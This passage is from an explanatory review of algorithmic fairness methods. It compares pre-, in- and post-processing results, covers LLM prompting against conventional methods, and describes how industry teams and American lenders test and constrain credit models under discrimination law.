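The best method depended on the criterion. Learned fair representations improved fairness most often, in 71% of cases, but seriously reduced predictive performance in 89%. Reweighing beat the simple Fairea baseline most often, in 77% of trials. Fairway, which removes ambiguous training records and then optimizes for performance and fairness together, gave the best trade-off most often, but in only 30% of comparisons. With race as the protected attribute, that share ranged from 66% on the COMPAS dataset to 9% on Adult.

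No stage was best overall. Seven of the 17 versions improved fairness in more than half of cases: four of the five pre-processing versions, one of the four in-processing versions and two of the seven post-processing versions.

### Thresholds on the most accurate model

In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) took the most accurate model they could find and gave each group its own decision threshold. No other method they tried achieved a better combination of accuracy and equalized odds.

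"Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness" argues that earlier comparisons put post-processing at a disadvantage in two ways. Researchers usually made post-processing equalize error rates exactly, while competing methods left a small gap and so kept more accuracy. The compared methods also often started from models of different quality.

To solve the first problem, Cruz and Hardt wrote a version of post-processing that accepts any limit on the gap. They measure the gap as the largest difference between any two groups in either the true or the false positive rate. The lender's model has differences of 0.20 and 0.15, so its gap is 0.20. Allowing a small gap can also avoid random decisions, which were needed for exact equality in one of their examples but not for a limit of 0.05.

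Their solution to the second problem is "unprocessing", choosing a model's thresholds to maximize its accuracy, ignoring fairness. Suppose the lender compares its present model (78.2% accurate, gap 0.20) with a constrained one (76.0% accurate, gap 0.05). Neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises the constrained model's accuracy only to 77.5%, its underlying scores are less informative than the present model's. The lender should then expect to do better by adjusting the present model's thresholds.

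The main experiment used five prediction tasks from the newer census data, with 0.6 to 2.3 million rows each and four racial groups. For each task, Cruz and Hardt:

1. Trained 1,000 models, using 50 random combinations of settings for each of 20 algorithms. Four algorithms were ordinary and 16 included a pre-processing or in-processing method.
2. Unprocessed all of them and picked the most accurate on validation data.
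3. Set thresholds on that one model for each permitted gap, in steps of 0.01.
4. Compared the results with all 1,000 original models on test data.

The adjusted model beat or matched every other model, within the margin of error, on all five tasks. Repeating the tests with only two racial groups and adding a medical survey gave the same result and brought the total to 11,000 models. Post-processing was also quick, while the reductions method took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model.

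The result concerns equalized odds and doesn't show that thresholds are best for other measures. To apply the thresholds, the lender must know each applicant's group and be legally allowed to use it. The datasets were also large tables, on which good models probably come close to the best possible scores. Hardt and colleagues had already proved that post-processing works well in that situation. A model trained on a lender's 1,000 records may fall far short of the best possible scores.

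These conditions help explain why the two experiments disagree. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, equalized-odds post-processing gave the best trade-off in only 4% of comparisons. But their version changed yes/no decisions at random instead of setting thresholds on scores, and they judged it by measures it was not designed to improve.

### The accuracy-fairness trade-off

If the labels and features are fixed, a limit on the gap can only rule out models, so the most accurate model within the limit can't be more accurate than the most accurate model overall. For example, accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.6% when the lender lowered group B's threshold to achieve equal opportunity.

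In practice, a team rarely starts with the best possible model, so a fairness method can improve accuracy too. Reweighing improved both fairness and performance in 27% of trials in the 2022 experiment. Cruz and Hardt also found that some fairness methods produced more accurate models than ordinary training, possibly because those methods used much more computing power. Such results show that the original model had room for improvement, but the fairness constraint itself may still have reduced accuracy, since a team could unprocess the better model and perhaps make it more accurate still.

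The apparent decline in performance also depends on how researchers measure it. Across the 11 performance measures in the 2022 experiment, the share of cases with a significant decline ranged from 42% to 66%. One reason is that a method that approves more people accepts more who will repay but also more who will default. Accuracy gives these two effects equal weight, though a lender may not. All of these measures treat the recorded labels as correct. If debt collectors recorded too many defaults in group B, a model that corrected for this would seem to lose accuracy.

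### Who gains and who loses

A smaller gap can come from helping one group, hurting the other, or both. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, looked at each group separately, using eight methods on 44 tasks. In the 32 tasks with a single sensitive attribute, the favored group's selection rate fell significantly in 52% of cases and rose in 7%. The other group's rate rose in 64% and fell in 3%. The average true positive rates followed the same pattern:

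| Method | Favored group | Other group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Reweighing | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Fair-SMOTE | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Adversarial training | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Equalized-odds post-processing | 0.66 | 0.63 |

Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum trade-off, although the gains and losses can be unequal. Fair-SMOTE, for example, raised one group's rate by about 8 points and lowered the other's by about 4. In the 12 tasks that combined two attributes, the most favored of the four groups usually lost and the least favored usually gained.

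Earlier studies of images and text had instead found leveling down, in which the favored group loses and nobody gains. In an image benchmark, Tan and colleagues tested 12 methods other than data augmentation on up to seven datasets each. Predictions got worse for both groups in 39 of the 83 combinations and better for both in 22. Data augmentation improved predictions for both groups on all seven datasets, but the gap widened on five of them because the favored group gained more.

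Zietlow and colleagues, one of the teams that found levelling down in images, suggest that image models fit their training data almost perfectly, satisfy the constraint there and then do badly on new images. The models in Chen and colleagues' experiments fit their training data less closely, with an average training error of 9%.

The choice of measure may explain part of the contrast. Chen and colleagues counted favorable decisions, while Tan and colleagues mostly used accuracy, and the same change can look different on each. When the lender equalized odds by randomly changing decisions, group B's true positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.69 and group A's fell from 0.85 to 0.69. That looks zero-sum, but accuracy fell in both groups, which looks like levelling down. It dropped from 79% to 72% in A and from 77% to 73% in B.

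Chen and colleagues also tried to avoid the losses by applying MirrorFair, one of the ensemble methods, only to the disadvantaged group. Compared with applying it to everyone, this raised the favored group's selection rate in 19 of 32 tasks and left accuracy statistically unchanged in 28. However, the statistical parity difference was significantly larger in 16 tasks and smaller in only one. The approach also requires about ten more approvals per 1,000 applicants, so a lender with a fixed budget would have to refuse other applicants.

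### Altered versions of the same data

Monjezi and colleagues tested whether the effects of eight practices, including feature selection, tuning and post-processing, would hold after small changes to a dataset. They inferred causal graphs from six datasets and generated new tables from slightly different versions of each graph. A program then searched for pairs of similar tables on which a practice had opposite effects, and a practice failed if the program found such a pair. The experiments described earlier tested each method on data much like its training data.

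Separate thresholds passed in 5 of 15 combinations of dataset and model, and the calibrated method of Pleiss and colleagues passed in 2. With logistic regression on Adult, separate thresholds increased the equal opportunity difference by 0.27 on one altered table and reduced it by 0.10 on another. On a dataset about students passing a course, they changed the difference by at most 0.03.

Tests on the original data would have missed much of this instability. Keeping only the best-scoring features left the gap on the original Adult data unchanged, but on altered versions it increased the gap by 0.23 or reduced it by 0.08. The settings that most affected fairness also changed from one version to another. (The paper's introduction calls the settings of logistic regression robust, but its results don't support this.)

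The program searched for failures, so 5 out of 15 is not an estimate of how often thresholds will work. The generated tables also depend on simple causal models that assume no hidden causes, and Monjezi and colleagues don't explain why particular practices failed. Still, the results are a reason to be cautious about Cruz and Hardt's findings, which are based on training and test data from the same survey and year.

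### Language models and conventional methods

Language models can make the same kinds of predictions from a written description of each person. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight conventional fairness methods with eight prompting methods, which differ mainly in how they choose the 16 solved examples in the prompt. The six tasks came from Adult, COMPAS and a dataset of 30,000 credit customers, and the main language model was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

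On average, the conventional methods had a 60% smaller equal opportunity difference and 11% higher accuracy. They were significantly better in 13 of 18 comparisons of fairness and 20 of 24 of performance. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5 and three other advanced models on the Adult dataset didn't change the overall result, though stronger models have come out since.

The results behind these averages vary widely between tasks. On COMPAS with sex as the protected attribute, a prompt with examples balanced by group and outcome had an equal opportunity difference of 0.03, compared with an average of 0.09 for the conventional methods, and was about as accurate. With race as the protected attribute, the same kind of prompt had a difference of 0.68. A team would need to test such a prompt on its own task before relying on it.

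Earlier studies had reported better results for prompting, but Li and colleagues found that those studies used test data with equal numbers of people from each group and with each outcome. On Adult, switching from such balanced data to a random sample increased the statistical parity difference by 138% on average. Balanced data would also shrink the gap for the lender's model. If half of each group repaid, its selection rates would be (0.85 + 0.30)/2 = 0.575 in group A and (0.65 + 0.15)/2 = 0.40 in group B. The gap would be 0.175 instead of 0.28, even though the approval rates for repayers and defaulters in each group would be unchanged.

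The equal opportunity difference also grew by 50%, which is harder to explain because this metric doesn't depend on the mix of outcomes. Chance is probably part of the reason, since a random sample of 512 people from Adult includes only about 20 high-earning women, compared with 128 in the balanced sample, and random errors tend to make small gaps look bigger.

Li and colleagues also trained language models on all the training data, which worked much better than prompting them with 16 examples. But compared with conventional methods, this training did not significantly improve fairness, and it improved predictive performance in only 37.5% of comparisons.

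### Correcting a measure or fixing a cause

Black and colleagues object to the usual approach of choosing a fairness measure and then adjusting the data, the training or the decisions to improve it. They argue that this can make a system look fair while leaving the source of the unfairness in place. They add that a loss of accuracy may be a sign that the team has intervened at the wrong stage. In the tax study, for example, fairness constraints reduced revenue, while predicting a different target increased it.

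In the lender example, lowering group B's threshold approves 32 more repayers but also 48 more defaulters. Suppose much of the gap comes from an income column that understates cash earnings, and that adding data on bank deposits raises B's true positive rate from 0.65 to 0.80 with no other changes. The lender would then approve 24 more repayers and no more defaulters, the gap would shrink to 0.05, and accuracy would rise to 80.6%.

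Finding the cause of a harm is difficult. In Black and colleagues' classroom study, 37 students worked in small teams and had 30 minutes to describe a harmful system, explain the harm and suggest remedies. The finance team blamed unequal lending on developers' biases. Several teams blamed "biased data" and proposed collecting more data without saying what was wrong with the existing data. A team studying online exams wanted to reduce false accusations of cheating by telling test-takers which behavior triggers a warning.

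Black and colleagues conclude that developers need better tools and guidelines for tracing harm to its source. But the students had no system or data to examine, and the study had no comparison group, so it can't show how well a professional team would do. The study still points to a practical advantage of post-processing, which can reduce a measured gap even when nobody knows its cause.

The two positions partly answer different questions. The experiments take the target, labels and available features as given and ask which method makes the best use of them. Cruz and Hardt explicitly leave open whether a team should equalize error rates at all. Black and colleagues ask whether the things the experiments take as given are themselves the problem. The table shows how much each stage has to accept:

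| Stage | What it can change | What it takes as given | Access it needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requirements | Target, population, permitted features and measure of fairness | The law and the organization's purpose | People with authority over the project; records of possible targets |
| Data preparation | Rows, features, labels and weights | The target and the measure | Training data, usually with sensitive attributes |
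| Model building | How the model uses the features | Labels and features | Training data and the learning algorithm; usually sensitive attributes during training |
| Training and testing: choosing a model | Settings, and which candidate the team uses | Labels, features and type of algorithm | Ability to retrain; sensitive attributes for comparing candidates |
| Training and testing: post-processing | Decisions and thresholds | The model's scores or decisions | The model's outputs; usually each person's group at decision time |
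| Verification and validation | Whether the model goes into use | The finished model and the chosen measure | Test data with groups and outcomes; for some proofs, the model's internals |
| Maintenance | Later decisions and versions, or whether use continues | Past decisions and the outcomes they left unseen | Live decisions, groups and later outcomes |

A team can also follow both pieces of advice. Cruz and Hardt recommend starting with the best available model, and better features are one way to get it. The lender could add bank deposits as a feature first, then adjust the thresholds if a gap remains.

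The two approaches conflict in practice when the target or labels are wrong. Thresholds that equalized errors in predicting health costs would still have overlooked Black patients whose needs exceeded their spending. None of the experiments above tests both approaches on the same flawed system, so the evidence for tracing causes comes mainly from individual examples such as the health and tax studies.

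### Combining interventions

Developers can also combine methods from different stages, and Fairway's results are some evidence that this helps. But Chen and colleagues tested Fairway only as a whole, so their experiments can't show whether its success came from cleaning the data, from the later optimization or from the combination.

The experiment by Cruz and Hardt shows more clearly how stages interact. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model already used a fairness method before they adjusted its thresholds. Two of these models used a pre-processing method that removes correlations with the sensitive attribute, and one used the grid version of the reductions method. Because the thresholds were adjusted last, they determined the final gap between groups, and the earlier method could help only by producing more informative scores.

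Combining methods can also worsen the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. In the tuning experiment by Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues, tuning alone barely changed one gap. Adding the reductions method nearly eliminated that gap but lowered accuracy by more than four points.

A team that combines methods also has to recalculate the later adjustments whenever it changes an earlier step. Suppose the lender has lowered group B's threshold to 0.35 and then adds a feature that raises the scores of creditworthy people in B. If the lender keeps the 0.35 threshold, it may approve more defaulters than necessary and create a gap that favors B.

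## What development teams use in practice

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the methods and ran them. Development teams work under deadlines and with incomplete records, and managers and lawyers can overrule them. Many teams now check their models for unfairness, but they use only a small share of the methods researchers have proposed.

### From improvised checks to routine work

*Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019), the first systematic study of industry teams, drew on interviews with 35 people at 10 large companies and a survey of 267 practitioners. In the survey, 21% of respondents said their team gave fairness "a lot" or "a great deal" of priority, and 36% said it gave fairness none. About half of those asked said their team had found a possible fairness problem, and most of the others suspected their products had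 undetected problems.

Teams mostly tried to fix fairness problems by changing their data. Among respondents whose teams had tried to solve such a problem, 73% had collected more training data, while most researchers at the time treated the dataset as fixed. Collecting the right data can be difficult. One developer worked on an image-captioning system that misidentified celebrities from some countries. The team couldn't easily choose new photographs because nobody on it knew what those celebrities looked like.

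Holstein and colleagues recruited through personal contacts and approached teams whose products had received bad press. Their participants may therefore have cared more about fairness than most.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of industry practitioners, covering privacy and transparency as well as fairness. In studies from before 2022, many participants had never heard of fairness toolkits. Studies published since 2023 often describe specialist jobs, established testing procedures and regular use of toolkits such as AIF360 and Fairlearn. Progress is uneven, though, and staff interviewed at a South American software company in 2025 were still improvising their tests.

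More than 120 of the 161 papers report that practitioners still lack expertise or training, and more than 120 report that companies still put other work first. Over 100 say that the available tools and guidelines are still too abstract to apply. These figures count papers that mention a problem, so they don't show what share of teams have it. Most of the studies relied on interviews, only two ran controlled experiments, and only nine included participants from Asia.

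A fairness toolkit can do harm when its users lack expertise. Deng and colleagues describe practitioners who ran all the measures in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to justify their model. Because the measures conflict, a team can usually find one that its model passes.

### Fairness libraries in public code

Public code shows more directly what developers do. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* examined 204 GitHub repositories and found that 71% used fairness libraries for learning, for example in tutorials and trial projects. The other 60 repositories addressed real problems, including credit approval and keeping patients in treatment. Most of these relied on basic quantities, such as the number of false positives. Only 17% directly used a ready-made group measure, and none used measures for individuals or for subgroups that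 combine several attributes.

In one paper's data on real-world projects that tried to reduce bias, 44.8% used in-processing, 37.9% pre-processing and 17.2% post-processing. These percentages fit counts of 13, 11 and 5 out of 29, but another breakdown in the same paper lists 25, 16 and 8 uses. Both sets of figures rank the three types in the same order, which also matches the amount of research on each. The numbers are too small and inconsistent to support more than this ranking, and companies keep most production code private.

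Many fairness libraries are dormant. In *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects*, Mim, Zohra and colleagues (2025) found 62 open-source fairness tools, but developers had updated only 32% of them within the past year. A team that builds a product on an abandoned library may have to maintain the library alone.

Most of the research behind fairness tools is far from industrial use. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) rated 95 studies on the nine-level technology readiness scale, where the top level means that a technology has been proven in operation.

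| Readiness level | Meaning | Studies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3–5 | Proof of concept or early validation | 50 |
| 6–7 | Demonstrated in a relevant environment | 26 |
| 8–9 | Complete, or proven in operation | 11 |

(The counts add up to only 87.) In 82 of the 95 studies, all the researchers worked at universities or research centers. Only seven studies addressed planning and seven addressed deployment, compared with 46 on implementation. The ratings are based on the work described in each paper, so they may not reflect later adoption. Reweighing, for example, became available to developers in AIF360 years after Kamiran and Calders published it.

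### How American lenders review a model

American lenders have had a legal duty not to discriminate for about 50 years, and for most of that time they have used algorithms. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about how lenders meet this duty. All the participants who worked at regulated lenders described a dedicated fair lending team. Procedures varied, but a full review typically went like this:

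1. **Triage.** The team rates each model's risk. A model that directly decides who gets a loan receives the deepest review.
2. **Variable review.** Staff check whether each feature has a sensible connection to creditworthiness and whether it is a proxy for a sensitive attribute. Some lenders keep lists of green features (acceptable), yellow ones (which need study) and red ones (banned).
3. **Disparity tests.** For high-risk models, the team compares results between groups.
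4. **Search for alternatives.** If the disparity is too large by the firm's own standard, the team looks for a less discriminatory model.
5. **Business decision.** Managers decide whether to use the alternative.

A common disparity test is the adverse impact ratio, which is what lenders call the ratio of selection rates. Another is the standardized mean difference, which is the gap between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. For example, if the groups average 0.60 and 0.48 and the standard deviation is 0.24, the standardized mean difference is 0.5.

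One institution instead compared a model's predictions with each group's past default rate, and considered the model low-risk if it didn't worsen the historical disparity. This test is weak because a model in the worked example could predict average default rates of 40% in group A and 60% in group B, matching the data, and still be much worse at identifying the creditworthy people in group B.

Except for mortgages, lenders generally don't have applicants' self-reported race. They estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines surname and address. Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B. The applicant's neighborhood is home to 3 in every 1,000 members of group B and 1 in every 1,000 members of group A. The estimated probability that the applicant belongs to group B is

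(0.4 × 3) / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) = 67%.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, indicated in a paper that lenders could use a method that estimates applicants' race, and many took that as permission. Because the regulator accepts an estimate, lenders also have a reason not to ask applicants about race.

### Two ways to search for a fairer model

Most participants said their firms mainly searched for alternatives by "drop-one" analysis, in which the team removes one feature, retrains the model, measures the disparity and repeats this for every feature. The method requires only one retraining per feature, but it can miss proxies that duplicate each other. For example, if an applicant's district and number of past moves reveal much the same information about group membership, removing either one changes little because the model can still use the other, and the analysis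 never tests removing both.

A few firms train thousands of candidate models with different features and settings, then choose the fairest of those that perform within 1% or 2% of the original. Several engineers considered drop-one analysis, which removes one feature at a time, inadequate for complex models, and one said it "doesn't work anymore". The interviews include no measurements to confirm this. However, the tuning experiments produced models with similar accuracy but very different fairness gaps, which a drop-one search could not have found.

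Many lenders also separate the people who build models from the people who test them. Only the testers can see demographic data, and at some firms the builders can't even see the test results. One engineer said builders would hear that a model had failed and needed changing, but not what was wrong with it. Some participants had left their jobs over this arrangement.

As a compromise, one lender gives model builders an automatic tool that estimates disparities without showing them anyone's race. The lender limits how often they can use it, because someone who ran 150 variations could gradually work out the hidden demographic information. Other firms let the same team build the best model it can and then test it for disparities.

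Even when a search finds a fairer model, the firm may not use it, because the fair lending team only gives advice. Executives can reject the model and accept the legal risk, and some firms tolerate no loss of performance. A vendor described modelers who would reject an alternative that scored 0.49 on a measure of how well a model separates defaulters from repayers, because the original scored 0.50, a difference of 2%. The vendor pointed out that firms may let a model get 2.5% or 5% worse with age before they retrain it, and asked why they couldn't accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity.

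### What the law lets each stage use

Lenders find two doctrines of American discrimination law hard to reconcile. Disparate treatment means basing a decision on a protected characteristic, such as race. Disparate impact, the doctrine behind the search at Upstart, means harming one group more than another without an adequate business justification. Lenders need to know or estimate people's groups to find a disparate impact, but many fear that using this information to fix it would count as disparate treatment.

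The lenders in the interviews therefore treat the same data differently at each stage:

| Use of group data | Example | Lenders' position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing a finished model | Adverse impact ratio | Routine, often with estimated race |
| Choosing among trained models | Search over features and settings | Acceptable to several firms |
| Training a model | Fairness constraints, adversarial training | Many avoid it; at least one firm used an adversarial method |
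| Deciding on applicants | Separate thresholds for each group | Prohibited as disparate treatment |

This rules out the method that did best in Cruz and Hardt's experiments and discourages the in-processing methods that researchers have studied most. Black and colleagues think lenders are too cautious about training. They reject the view that the law bars all use of demographic data during development, though their study doesn't set out the legal argument. Until a court or regulator clearly says that the law allows some use, a cautious lender has little reason to rely on their view.

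Federal enforcement has weakened. By June 2026 the CFPB had finalized a rule removing liability for disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Courts have consistently found that the act itself prohibits disparate impact, and the CFPB's change doesn't settle that question. The Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, also prohibits it. Lenders still face some risk of lawsuits, but less pressure from the regulator that used to ask for these tests.

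In the European Union, data protection law is the main obstacle. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of especially sensitive data, which includes ethnicity and health but not sex or age. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception for high-risk systems, including most systems that score people's creditworthiness. Providers of these systems may process especially sensitive data to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic or anonymized records, wouldn't be enough. They must protect the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The exception makes it easier to test and repair a model, but it doesn't authorize a lender to apply different thresholds to different ethnic groups.

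### Why teams use so little of the research

Missing group data is an obstacle in many industries. Holstein and colleagues found that companies serving American schools often couldn't collect pupils' demographics. One hiring team built a tool to estimate sex and ethnicity from names and internet addresses, but found it unreliable and abandoned it. Lenders have had an accepted way to estimate race for years, yet most still rely on drop-one analysis, so better data would help but wouldn't be enough. Lenders have no comparable method for attributes such as disability.

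Some teams don't use fairness tools because the tools don't fit their problems, but this explains more in some fields than in others. Most toolkits assess classifiers, so they offer little to a team whose chatbot gives offensive answers. Lenders, however, make yes/no decisions from tables of personal data, which is exactly the kind of problem researchers study. They avoid the newer methods mainly for legal and organizational reasons, and partly because they must consider many more groups than the usual two or four, where reducing one gap can widen another.

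Voria, Lambiase and colleagues (2024), in *From Expectation to Habit*, surveyed 181 practitioners about fairness toolkits. The strongest predictor of their intention to use one was the belief that it would help them do their job, and the strongest predictor of actual use was habit. Ease of use, colleagues' opinions and organizational support had no statistically significant effect.

That last result seems to contradict the many studies in which practitioners blame their employers, possibly because Voria and colleagues favored participants who already knew about fairness toolkits. Their survey would mostly miss people whose employers had never given them a reason to learn about them. The finding about habit also explains little, since people who often use a tool will naturally call that a habit.

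In interviews, practitioners often cite limited resources, usually a lack of time and staff, and startups struggle more than large companies. None of these studies measured the cost of a fairness review or the money lost by using a fairer model. A firm could reasonably object to a loss of profit like the 3.6% Upstart's monitor estimated, but some lenders reject fairer models over far smaller differences in performance without estimating the effect on profit.

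The lending interviews strongly support legal caution as an explanation for which methods firms avoid. Legal caution doesn't fully explain why some firms do so little, because other firms under the same laws run large searches. One lender often skipped statistical tests for models based on ordinary credit data because it was confident it could defend those models as common practice.

The evidence is strongest for **weak incentives**. Participants said lenders test for discrimination mainly because regulators examine them regularly, even without a complaint, and that lenders worry more about these examinations than about lawsuits. A vendor who also knew the insurance industry saw no regular bias testing there and thought insurers would start only if the law required it. Regulators' expectations also limit what firms test for. One engineer said firms tested mostly for race and sex because regulators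 seemed satisfied with that, although the law also protects other groups.

Regulatory examinations can reward lenders for paperwork as well as results. When a lender wants to keep a model with a disparity, it often prepares a memo for the regulator that lists the tests, any alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them. One engineer said many institutions want "a credible performance" of a search for a better model.

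The evidence on incentives comes from interviews with people about their own industry, and the study included no small lenders. The CFPB's retreat will allow a stronger test of what the interviewees said. If examinations were the main reason lenders did this work, they should now do less of it, but the interviews took place too early to show whether they have.
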